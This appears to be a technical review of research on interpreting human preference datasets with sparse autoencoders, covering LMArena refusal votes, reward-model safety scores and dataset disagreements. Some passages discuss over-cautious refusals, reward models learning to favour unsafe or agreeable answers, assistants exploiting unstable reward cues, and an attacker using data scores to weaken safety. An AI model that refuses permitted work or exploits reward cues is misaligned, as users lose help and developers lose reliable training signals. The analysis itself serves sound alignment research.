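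Other results suggest that irrelevance doesn't fully explain the penalty. The penalty for sustainability is much larger than those for the other themes. It also varies significantly with annotators' politics and country, which would be surprising if the remark were just off-topic for everyone, though people may tolerate a digression more when they support the cause. If individual coefficients follow the normal distribution that Movva and colleagues assume, with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, about 10 percent of annotators favour sustainability. The feature also has one of the ten strongest coefficients on this dataset, and all ten remained significant in a joint regression. Another of the ten is giving direct, practical suggestions without reframing the question, so the penalty isn't due only to the lack of a direct answer, as that feature measures it.

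A more decisive check would separate the prompts by relevance. Suppose that, of 1,000 pairs that differ on sustainability, 900 have prompts unrelated to the environment and 100 have prompts where it matters. If the response about sustainability wins 270 of the 900 and 60 of the 100, it wins 33 percent overall, as in the real data. But the change is −40 points on the unrelated prompts and +20 on the relevant ones. The published average is therefore compatible with judges who like environmental advice when it is relevant.

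The annotators' written explanations are another source of evidence. One annotator cited locally sourced, sustainable and organic ingredients to explain a choice. The response described a restaurant in Barcelona and its paella, and it is natural to mention where ingredients come from in that context. One comment proves little, but a researcher could sort all the explanations for sustainability pairs into complaints about relevance and complaints about sustainability itself.

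The feature can do harm even if it is spurious. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on these labels could penalise environmental advice even where it is relevant, for example when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions. The developer can remedy this by adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the better response discusses it.

### Editing only the suspected trait

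Controls and subgroups can only adjust for measured traits. Editing a response can also account for unmeasured ones, because a researcher changes one trait, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the verdict changes. Two methods from 2026 do this with models as judges.

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) studies classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether the second sentence contains a negation. After the statistical tests on the discovery and validation sets, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation is unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's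 predictions before and after the edit. They count the classifier as using a pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points and the drop is statistically significant.

Ten patterns reached this stage. BERT, an older language model, used nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Both were trained on the same data, so an association in the data doesn't show whether a particular model will learn it.

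The pattern with the strongest association failed the test on both models. It combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, and it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 10. Ravuru and Srivastava take this failure as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But they report an average drop of 7.4 points for this pattern, larger than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so it may have failed because there were too few examples.

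In film reviews, by contrast, words such as "superb" strongly predicted positive ratings, but none of the 13 word patterns tested on two datasets passed the edit test. The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, and they hardly changed BERT's predictions. A feature that predicts the label only because it expresses what the label measures should fail this test.

For preference data, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the statistical stages, using the reward-model test RewardBench 2. In its safety section, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. This result doesn't show whether the apology matters or only the refusal, which could be tested by removing "I'm sorry" from a refusal.

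*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the responses. A language model reads two responses and suggests traits that could explain why one scored higher. A second model adds each trait to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. The explanation passes only if adding the trait raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

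| Source of the explanation, for the reward model FsfairX | Adding the trait raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a fixed list | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer trained on the results of earlier edits | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Only 36 percent of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, although it can write plausible ones. Even the trained explainer failed about half the time. If an irrelevant edit moved the score up or down at random, it would pass both tests 25 percent of the time, so GPT-4o did not do much better than chance.

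The edits can also mislead. In one printed example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the suggested trait is answering the question directly before giving context. The lower-scored response wrongly said that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score by 2.7, but this changed the order and also supplied a clear, correct answer. Removing the trait is a cleaner test, because the edited response still says that cattle can't fly, only later. That edit lowered the score by 1.3. Language models rated such edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only the intended trait, so a high rating doesn't rule out this kind of side effect. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their own edits can't hold every other property of a text fixed.

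Both methods test a model, which can score any number of edited texts. The people who labelled a preference dataset are usually no longer available, but researchers can recruit new judges. For the outfit request, a researcher could give them two versions of an answer about the black tuxedo, one with an added sentence on renting it to reduce waste and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length. The researcher would repeat the test on prompts where waste is relevant. If the true penalty is 34 points, about 70 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent level. Distinguishing a penalty of 34 points on unrelated prompts from none on relevant ones takes about 140 comparisons of each kind. This takes little work compared with collecting a preference dataset, and it is the best available check on whether judges react to the trait itself.

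### Whether another training run would find the feature

An SAE starts training from random weights, so different starting points can lead to different features. To examine this, Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs with different random seeds on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. In a separate comparison, they replaced OpenAI's embedding model with an open one based on ModernBERT. They matched each feature to the one in the other run whose description was most similar, and print five matches for each comparison.

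Some of the matches are close, such as "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" from one seed and "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information" from the other. Other matches are looser. With ModernBERT, the nearest match to a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act is a feature for brief answers without specifics, even though judges might well reward the first and penalize the second.

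Movva and colleagues conclude that the features don't depend on one seed or embedding model, but five examples from one dataset are weak evidence for that. Every feature has a nearest neighbour in the other run, even if that run didn't find the same feature. The share of features with a good match therefore matters more than a few examples, and the paper doesn't report that share. Features with similar names can also have different effects, as the two Reddit features for long, detailed replies show.

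A better test would run both SAEs on the same pairs and correlate their feature activations, ignoring the sign of the correlation because a feature's sign is arbitrary. The researcher would then match features one to one and report the share with a correlation above a cutoff such as 0.7.

Research on larger SAEs gives reason to run this test. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained identically except for the random seed can learn substantially different features. Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder, which calculates all activations in one step. Their method instead searches for the best activations for each input before every update of the decoder. Compared with the average of six kinds of SAE, its learned directions were 17.6 percent more consistent across seeds, and its activations 35.9 percent more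 consistent.

In tests on artificial data with known features, a common type of SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly when there were 3,072 of them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between true and learned directions. With 12,288 true features, the similarity fell to 0.18. Agreement between runs with different random seeds closely tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features, so disagreement between two runs is a useful warning even when nobody knows the true features.

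Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about SAEs. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components. Common features were the most likely to persist.

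WIMHF's SAE, with 32 features, is far smaller than any of these. This should help in some ways, because it has few directions to learn and a typical feature is active on about one pair in eight, which gives each feature plenty of examples. But Peng and colleagues' theory gives a reason for concern. It guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with everything the SAE has no room for. If the frequency of true features falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to the square root of the SAE's size. For 32 features, that is about six, multiplied by an unknown constant. Their simulations recover many more features than the guarantee requires, but 32 features still leave out a lot, and two runs could merge the remaining differences in different ways. The theory also concerns embeddings of single texts with positive activations,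 whereas WIMHF uses differences and signed activations. Results from large SAEs therefore don't settle whether WIMHF's features are stable across runs. Training ten small SAEs on each dataset would test this and would take little compute.

A related control is to repeat the procedure with an embedding model with random weights. Its outputs would still depend on the words in a response, so some of its features might get readable names. If those features scored as well as the trained model's, a readable name would not be evidence that a feature reflects anything the trained model had learned about meaning. This would matter less for WIMHF than for research on the embedding model itself, because a feature that tracks a word can still predict votes.

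Unlike the other three problems, instability mainly makes the list of preferences incomplete, since another run might have turned up one that this run missed. Pooling the named features from several runs reduces that risk, provided the correction for multiple testing counts every feature in the pool. Once a feature has a name, a language model can mark new pairs for the concept and a regression can test it without any SAE. If the sustainability penalty passes that test, it is real even if it didn't appear in nine other runs.

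### A checklist for reported preferences

| Possible error | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The effect shrinks towards zero on new pairs | Correct for every test, rerun with random labels, and estimate the effect on held-out pairs |
| Real but trivial effect | A tiny p-value with a win rate close to 50 percent | Set a minimum effect in advance and read the confidence interval |
| Wrong name | Pairs that fit the name but don't activate the feature have a different win rate | Have a language model mark held-out pairs for the named concept and use the marks in the regression |
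| Trait the judges did not value | The effect changes with the type of prompt or when a companion trait is held fixed | Separate prompts by relevance, then edit only the trait and ask new judges |
| Unstable feature | No feature in a second run has similar activations | Train several SAEs and match features by their activations on the same pairs |

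## What seven datasets were found to reward and how the findings were used

Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF on seven public preference datasets and trained a separate SAE on each. The table gives a few of the features they found. A win-rate change of −31 means that a response with the feature beats an equally long response without it about 35 percent of the time.

| Dataset | Who labelled the pairs | Source of the responses | Selected features and win-rate changes |
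|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website, by vote | Two anonymous chatbots | Markdown formatting +19; cautious, noncommittal framing −21; refusing −31 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | One model, told to write four answers with diverse values | Direct, practical suggestions +36; sustainability −34; prose instead of lists −48 |
| PRISM | About 1,500 participants from 75 countries | 21 models, sampled separately at high temperature | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply +44; withholding opinions on controversial topics −14 |
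| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | Language models, sampled at high temperature | Neutral, non-profane tone +14; uncertainty or deflection −14; engaging with violent or illegal requests −14 |
| Reddit | Reddit users, by upvote | Comments by other users | Concise, direct advice +31; informal language or slang +7; brief, non-substantive reply −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Not stated in the WIMHF paper | Not stated in the WIMHF paper | Definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing +9; fulfilling a harmful request −34 |
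| Tulu 3 | Not stated in the WIMHF paper | Partly the model being trained, partly other models | Coherent, fluent language +43; fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines +10; short, minimal response −34 |

People supplied the labels in the first five datasets, but under different conditions. LMArena's voters ask their own questions and don't learn which models answered until they have voted, according to *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the website under its earlier name. Reddit users were not comparing two comments side by side. The PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu results may partly reflect the preferences of AI judges, so they are weaker evidence about what people like.

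Judges' preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting recur across the datasets. Earlier research had found both, which is some reassurance that the method works. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset.

HH-RLHF's annotators penalised responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, probably because they wanted an answer where one was possible. That preference is unsurprising, but a model can also satisfy it by never sounding unsure, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF increased overconfidence. A developer who sees this feature in the list can add pairs in which the better response admits that it doesn't know.

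### How sampling shapes what the labels can show

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but the measurable preferences in the two datasets are very different.

PRISM's features mostly concern style, tone and whether a response engages with the question. For example, one response gives substantive information on abortion or religion and the other declines. Three of the 23 named features are about whether the response mentions being an AI or a conversational assistant. Community Alignment's 31 named features describe content, such as luxury, outdoor activities, spiritual reflection or technological solutions, and none are about refusing or being an AI.

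Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to sampling. PRISM drew on 21 models that differed in how cautious and capable they were, so its pairs differ in those ways too. Community Alignment asked a single model for responses reflecting diverse values, so its pairs vary in content but are fairly constant in style. This explanation is plausible, but the participants and their prompts also differed. A researcher could test it without annotators by sampling responses to Community Alignment's prompts from many models, as PRISM did, and training a new SAE on the pairs.

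The same check is useful before a developer pays for labels. A team that wants to know how people feel about refusals would learn little from Community Alignment's pairs, and a team interested in sustainability would learn little from PRISM's. On 23 percent of PRISM's pairs, only one response gave an informative answer, and it won about 72 percent of the time. That preference is obvious, so those labels reveal less about the participants' values than choices between two informative answers would.

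When both responses engaged, PRISM's participants seem to have wanted balance. They favoured a neutral tone that avoided partisan language (+9) and disliked both definitive opinions (−8) and a refusal to give any opinion (−14). But another feature, named "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone", has a change of −8. The feature names don't explain why participants favoured one kind of neutrality and disliked another, so anyone who wants to train a model on this finding would need to read the response pairs.

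### Where the datasets disagree

Each SAE learns its own features, so the features' coefficients aren't directly comparable across datasets. Movva and colleagues instead used GPT-5-mini's marks for the 12 general descriptions mentioned earlier, such as "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice", so that each win-rate change refers to the same written concept in each dataset. They compared five datasets this way, leaving out PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu, and excluded a concept from any dataset where it appeared in fewer than 5 percent of pairs.

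Preferences in Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in the other three datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants penalised it more than any other concept on the list. A critical stance that emphasised harms made a response more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win on Community Alignment.

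The finding about jokes on Reddit is less secure than the one about informality. In the list from Reddit's own SAE, the feature for responding with a joke or one-liner has a change of only +3 points. Twelve of the 25 named features are statistically significant, and 12 have changes of at least 6 points, so the joke feature probably isn't significant. The evidence that Reddit users reward jokes therefore comes mainly from GPT-5-mini's marks.

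These contrasts also don't show that the groups of judges have different tastes, because the prompts and responses differ even though the marks use the same wording for each concept. The same person might enjoy a joke from one Reddit user to another but reject a joke from a chatbot answering a question about abortion. Separating taste from context requires different judges to label the same pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues did this for people and AI models in the comparison described earlier, which is also the closest later use of WIMHF's approach.

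The conflict matters to a developer who combines datasets, whatever its cause. Fulfilling a harmful request has a change of −34 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the refusal wins about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent on LMArena. If the requests were similar and the developer mixed equal numbers of such pairs, refusals would win 51 percent of the time, and the combined labels would show almost no overall preference for or against refusing.

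A reward model trained on both datasets might score refusals differently depending on the request, rather than averaging the two datasets' preferences. Because its input includes the prompt, it could learn to reward refusals of requests that resemble PKU-SafeRLHF's and penalise refusals of requests that resemble LMArena's. The assistant's safety would then depend partly on how a user phrases a request. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets may have unexpected effects, but they did not train a model on a mixture to test this.

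### Refusals on LMArena

Refusing the user's request has the largest win-rate change on LMArena, −31. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, the other response often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly picked it.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found a similar pattern without an SAE. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, used them to train a classifier to recognise refusals and the reasons given for them, and applied it to almost 50,000 comparisons from the same website.

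| Type of response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

If ties are left out, as in WIMHF's regressions, ethical refusals won 14 percent of the time, a much larger penalty than WIMHF found. One likely reason is that WIMHF's feature covers more than explicit refusals. More than four in ten of the pairs on which it is active contain none, and the evasions and partial answers in those pairs may have lost less often. Pasch's percentages also don't control for length, and refusals tend to be short.

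In Pasch's data, responses that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task did as well as normal answers, so voters probably objected to not getting an answer rather than to the moral comment. WIMHF's 21-point penalty for cautious, noncommittal framing seems to contradict this because that feature covers disclaimers, but it also covers hypotheticals and attributing views to third parties, which can leave a question unanswered.

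### Reversing the votes

Earlier research had found that training on LMArena's votes makes models less safe. To counter this, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest activations of the refusal feature. They then trained a small reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

With the original votes, the reward model scored 8.9 percent on the benchmark's safety section, where guessing would score 25 percent, because it had learned to score unsafe responses higher. With 1,000 votes flipped, it scored 46.2 percent. Its scores on the other sections, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

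This is a large improvement for so few edits, given that the two LMArena releases Movva and colleagues used contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. The edits probably work because they target the clearest cases, which a random sample of 1,000 pairs would mostly miss. But the repaired model still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. The experiment also didn't train an assistant with the repaired reward model, so it doesn't show how such an assistant would behave.

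Flipping a label assumes that the refusal was the better response. Four examples in the paper, all with very strong activations, show that this isn't always clear. In one, the model refused a request for a sexual story, as most developers would want. In another, it refused a request for a mock interview with a plane crash survivor, in which the user wanted hints that the survivor had eaten the other passengers. The winning response only implied this, and plenty of published fiction is more explicit, so a developer could reasonably side with the voters.

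More such cases probably appear further down the ranking. Pasch notes that many ethical refusals on the website were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including dark humour, hypothetical scenarios and cheating in video games. Voters were also more tolerant of refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive. WIMHF's feature uses the difference between two responses but not the prompt, so it can't reliably separate a justified refusal from an over-cautious one.

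The benchmark may not reveal the problem either. Ravuru and Srivastava found that an apologetic refusal was the strongest surface pattern in the safety section of RewardBench 2. If the correct response there is usually the refusal, a reward model that favours every refusal will score well. A developer would also need a test with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Over-caution has drawbacks outside the voting website too. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of deployed models to compare conversations in which a chatbot refused a prompt with ones in which it answered a nearly identical prompt, and estimated how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in the share of users who continued, and six showed no clear effect. These estimates don't separate good refusals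 from bad ones.

A developer can reduce the risk by reading a random sample of the pairs before flipping them. If 20 out of 100 sampled refusals are over-cautious, the true share among all 1,000 is probably between 13 and 29 percent. It would then be safer to flip only the pairs whose prompts a moderation tool or human reviewer flags as harmful.

The swap could also introduce errors. Suppose voters chose the unsafe response in 950 of the 1,000 pairs. Flipping every label would make the refusal the winner in those 950 pairs but the unsafe response the winner in the other 50. Movva and colleagues don't say whether they skipped pairs that the refusal had already won. Marking the refusal as the winner in every selected pair would avoid the problem.

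Removing the pairs is more cautious, because it discards the voters' judgment without inventing an opposite one. Movva and colleagues report no comparison with removal. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested removal with a related method. They trained an SAE on a reward model's activations rather than on text embeddings, selected 32 features related to safety, and used them to score every pair in two safety datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF. Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs improved the safety of a newly trained reward model. They also showed that an attacker could use the same scores to make a model less safe.

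Neither flipping nor removal adds a better response to the data. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which direct refusals produced the most negative reactions of the refusal strategies tested, and partial compliance the least negative. For the plane crash interview, a response could keep the survivor's evasive answers and leave out anything gruesome. A developer who wants a model to learn to respond this way has to write or sample such responses and collect new labels.

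### What the flips did to the leaderboard

LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots by Elo rating, a score based on each model's wins and losses. A 50-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 57 percent. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings after flipping the same 1,000 pairs, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high ratings tended to lose the most points, which suggests that they refused less often.

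The original ratings therefore partly reward answering unsafe requests, which gives developers a commercial reason to care about refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used LMArena data to model how moderation policies affect market shares.

The adjusted ratings have the opposite bias if some of the refusals were over-cautious, because each flip turns a refusal into a win. Removing those votes instead of flipping them would be more neutral. Suppose a model won 500 of 1,000 votes and lost 100 of them by refusing. Flipping those 100 votes raises its win rate to 60 percent, a gain of about 70 Elo points against equally rated opponents. Removing them leaves 500 wins out of 900, a gain of about 39 points. Nearly half of the apparent gain from flipping would come from counting refusals as wins rather than from ignoring votes for unsafe answers.

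### Personalising one preference

Some disagreements between annotators are harmless, and a developer may want to respect them instead of averaging them. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's coefficient varies between annotators in Community Alignment. The preference between prose and lists varied most. Its average coefficient is −0.37, which favors lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, so an annotator one standard deviation above the average is roughly indifferent and one standard deviation below strongly prefers lists. An estimated 18 percent of annotators prefer prose.

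They first fitted a shared model to the less active annotators. For each more active annotator, they adjusted only the prose-or-lists coefficient, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The coefficient started at the shared value and moved away only as far as the person's choices justified. With 16 conversations, this raised AUC on the person's remaining choices by 1.1 percent. With fewer conversations, selecting those whose responses differed most in format helped more than selecting at random.

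The gain is small, but the developer knows exactly what the model has adapted to. The model can give one user paragraphs and another bullet points without also learning to agree with their politics. A less selective approach is to build a general profile of the user. For example, *MoF* (2026) passes embeddings of a user's history through an SAE and uses the output to decide how to combine components that all users share.

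These datasets may contain little individual variation for broader personalisation to learn. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part. On 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new users, learning a personal part from only five pairs made predictions about one point worse. The method did recover individual tastes that the researchers planted in artificial data, so it can detect strong ones.

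The two results are compatible. Eldagla and colleagues let the personal part vary along several learned directions at once, which leaves more room to fit noise, whereas WIMHF adjusts a single coefficient already known to vary. The studies also use different measures, and AUC can improve slightly without much change in how often the model picks the right response. Movva and colleagues tested personalisation only on Community Alignment, and they say its annotators supplied too little data to estimate many personal coefficients reliably.

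## How much of the preference signal the features cover

A feature list can cover most of the predictable preference signal, as measured by AUC, and still leave out the judges' real reasons. Suppose judges always choose the more accurate answer, and accurate answers tend to be more detailed. A feature for detail would then predict many of their choices, even if the list had no feature for accuracy, their only reason for choosing.

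### The share of predictable preference

Movva and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the labels on five datasets. The first was a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, which reads the prompt and the responses. The others were logistic regressions, one on the embedding difference and one on the SAE's activations. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are AUCs. The last two show the SAE's gain over guessing (AUC minus 0.5) divided by the gain of each of the other two methods.

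| Dataset | Reward model | Embedding difference | SAE features | SAE share of reward model's gain | SAE share of embeddings' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% | 94% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% | 98% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% | 89% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% | 80% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% | 59% |
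| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% | 84% |

Results vary widely by dataset around the 67 percent average. On LMArena, a few features predict the votes almost as well as a reward model does. On HH-RLHF, the features do only a little better than guessing, so WIMHF's list for that dataset leaves out most of what made the annotators' choices predictable.

The SAE features can have a high share without making accurate predictions. Their AUC is highest on Reddit, but their share is larger on LMArena because the reward model does worst there.

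In the table, AUC falls by an average of 0.063 between the reward model and the embeddings, and by another 0.030 between the embeddings and the SAE features, so two thirds of the loss happens before the SAE is involved. On HH-RLHF the two losses are 0.142 and 0.060. The second loss is larger only on LMArena, where both are tiny. A better SAE could recover little more than the second loss, which helps explain why larger SAEs did not predict the labels better.

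The first loss is harder to interpret because the reward model and the regression differ in several ways. The reward model takes the prompt as input, can combine information nonlinearly, and adjusts its internal representation to fit the labels during training. The regression uses fixed embeddings of the responses and can only add up their weighted differences. Some of the missing signal may be present in the embeddings in a form that a linear model can't use.

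These AUCs are also based on the SAE's activations, while a developer reads the features' names. In earlier tests of HypotheSAEs on restaurant reviews, replacing activations with judgments based on names lost some predictive information. Movva and colleagues don't report this comparison for WIMHF. Someone reading its lists could probably reproduce less than 67 percent of the preference signal, but nobody has measured how much less.

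### Noisy labels and the ceiling

The reward model stands in for the best possible predictor, which is unknown. On Community Alignment, a reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred response 68.7 percent of the time, only slightly more often than one with 3 billion, at 68.6 percent. This may be partly because some labels are noise.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 683 pairs of ratings in which the same PRISM participant had scored the same or nearly the same exchange on a scale from 0 to 100. In 136 of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. This person probably had no stable opinion about the greeting.

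These were ratings of single responses, so they don't show how often the same people would reverse a choice between two responses. Someone could score everything 20 points lower one day and still rank the responses in the same order. Given these ratings, though, some of the recorded choices would probably change if the judges chose again.

Random choices lower the AUC of every predictor. If judges choose at random in a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, and A and B win equally often, then

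$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1-\varepsilon)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{no noise}} - 0.5).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, even a perfect model of the judges' tastes would reach only 0.9. For noise alone to explain the reward models' average of 0.766, judges would have to choose at random in 47 percent of comparisons. That seems too high, so the reward models probably also fail to capture some real preferences, including tastes that differ between judges.

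Random choices scale the gains of the SAE features and the reward model by the same factor, $1-\varepsilon$, which cancels when one gain is divided by the other. They therefore don't explain why the share is 30 percent on HH-RLHF and 93 percent on LMArena. But noisy labels can also make training harder, which probably hurts a reward model more than a regression with a few dozen weights. That would make the SAE's share look too high.

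Inconsistency can also be systematic. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. A model can learn this pattern, which would then count as part of the predictable signal.

The reward model is also an imperfect benchmark. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) concludes that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features. If some of a reward model's lead over a feature list comes from such cues, the list can have lower measured coverage without missing anything the judges valued. A developer would still want to know about those cues, since an assistant trained on the reward could learn to exploit them.

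### What the embeddings leave out

Correctness is the most obvious thing the features miss. WIMHF removes prompts with objectively correct answers, so the shares in the table don't cover those prompts. Answers to the remaining prompts can still contain factual errors. A judge who notices that a travel answer names the wrong airport will probably reject it for a reason the features can't capture. Movva and colleagues suggest that correctness in relation to the prompt may explain part of the gap between the features and reward models, but they did not measure how much.

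Traits that depend on the prompt are a separate problem. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a linear model of a difference amounts to scoring each reply and subtracting:

$$w\cdot(e_{r_A}-e_{r_B}) = w\cdot e_{r_A} - w\cdot e_{r_B}.$$

When the embeddings contain only the responses, a response gets the same score whatever the prompt. "I can't help with that" scores the same whether the user asked for bomb-making instructions or a bread recipe. HH-RLHF's annotators disliked both evasive answers and answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, so a fixed score for refusing is likely to be wrong for many of the dataset's pairs.

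Agreement with the user is the clearest example of this difficulty. Suppose half of the users favour nuclear power and half oppose it. In each pair, one response supports it and the other opposes it, and judges always choose the one that agrees with the user. The response supporting nuclear power then wins exactly half the time. An SAE might learn a feature for supporting nuclear power, but the feature's win-rate change would be zero, so the analysis would miss the judges' only preference.

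The regression needs an interaction term that combines the user's view with the responses' positions. Adding the user's view as a separate variable wouldn't help, because it is the same for both responses. Let $s$ be 1 if the user favours nuclear power and −1 if not, and let $d$ be 1 if response A is the one in favour and −1 if B is. Response A agrees with the user whenever $s \times d = 1$, so the product predicts every choice, even though $s$ and $d$ predict nothing without it, even together.

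Responses often reveal part of the prompt. An answer that begins by recommending a trip to Rome for under $1,000 shows the user's budget, and one that begins with "You're right" is visibly agreeing with the user. Movva and colleagues suggest that this is why leaving out the prompt makes so little difference on average. But none of the 160 feature names in WIMHF's lists mentions agreeing with the user's opinion. The closest is a Reddit feature for direct answers that don't redirect, defer or challenge the premise. Other research has found evidence that people reward agreement, so its absence from the lists is more likely a limit of the method than a sign that these judges didn't care about it.

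Movva and colleagues tested two ways of adding the prompt. Embedding each response together with its prompt raised the average AUC from 0.717 to 0.722, and adding interaction terms between the prompt and response embeddings raised it to 0.726. These averages are higher than the 0.703 in the table, so they probably cover a different set of datasets. Interaction terms helped more on HH-RLHF, where they raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap between the embeddings and the reward model.

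Kirin's experiments help explain why the other four fifths remain. Kirin ran HH-RLHF conversations with each candidate reply through a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter language model and trained small classifiers on its hidden states. A linear classifier picked the preferred reply in 61.5 percent of held-out pairs, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately picked it in 64.9 percent. Choosing the longer reply was correct 51.8 percent of the time.

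If score differences follow a normal distribution, those accuracies correspond to AUCs of about 0.66 and 0.71. Both are well below the fine-tuned reward model's 0.789, even though the frozen model saw the conversation. This suggests that much of the gap on HH-RLHF comes from using a representation not trained on the labels, and a smaller part from using a linear model. The comparison is rough because Kirin used a different model, averaged its hidden states over the last 384 tokens, and did not filter the prompts as WIMHF does.

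As future work, Movva and colleagues propose an SAE that takes the prompt into account, or feature weights that vary with the prompt. Varying the weights would be easier to try, since it only changes the regression. It could show, for example, that users dislike evasion except after dangerous requests. But it would need a suitable feature to start from, and an SAE trained only on responses may not have learned one.

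### Checking the list against annotators' reasons

Many annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, so Movva and colleagues could check whether WIMHF's features include the annotators' own reasons. WIMHF never uses these explanations. For 5,000 random pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features most active on the pair. It found a match for 60.4 percent of the explanations, compared with 33.3 percent when the active features were replaced with four random inactive ones.

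A third of the explanations match features that were not active on the pair, probably because some features are general enough to fit many comments. If the four features match independently, each active feature has about a 21 percent chance of matching, compared with 10 percent for each inactive one. An active feature is therefore about twice as likely to match, which is good evidence that the SAE picks up differences that annotators noticed.

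The 60.4 percent match rate is weaker evidence about what the annotators liked, because the judge model was told to ignore direction. Under its instructions, the feature "does not discuss AI" matches an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI. This rule is practical because each description covers only the positive end of a feature, but it means that the 60.4 percent includes cases where the annotator's comment contradicts the preference that WIMHF reports. A stricter version would reverse the description whenever the activation is negative, then count a match only if the annotator praised a trait that the chosen response showed more than the rejected one.

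The test also requires only one match, so an annotator who mentions tone, accuracy and layout counts as covered even if the list contains only layout. The annotators chose among four responses, so some comments may be about a response that isn't in the pair.

In some of the failures, a feature came close to the annotator's reason without capturing it. One response divided a 20-minute film into timed sections, and the annotator chose it because it was the most structured, but the most active feature was about time management. In another case, the annotator valued a response for clearly stating which operating system a design program runs on, but the most active feature was an impersonal, analytical style. Such a specific fact is unlikely to recur often enough in a dataset to become one of 32 features.

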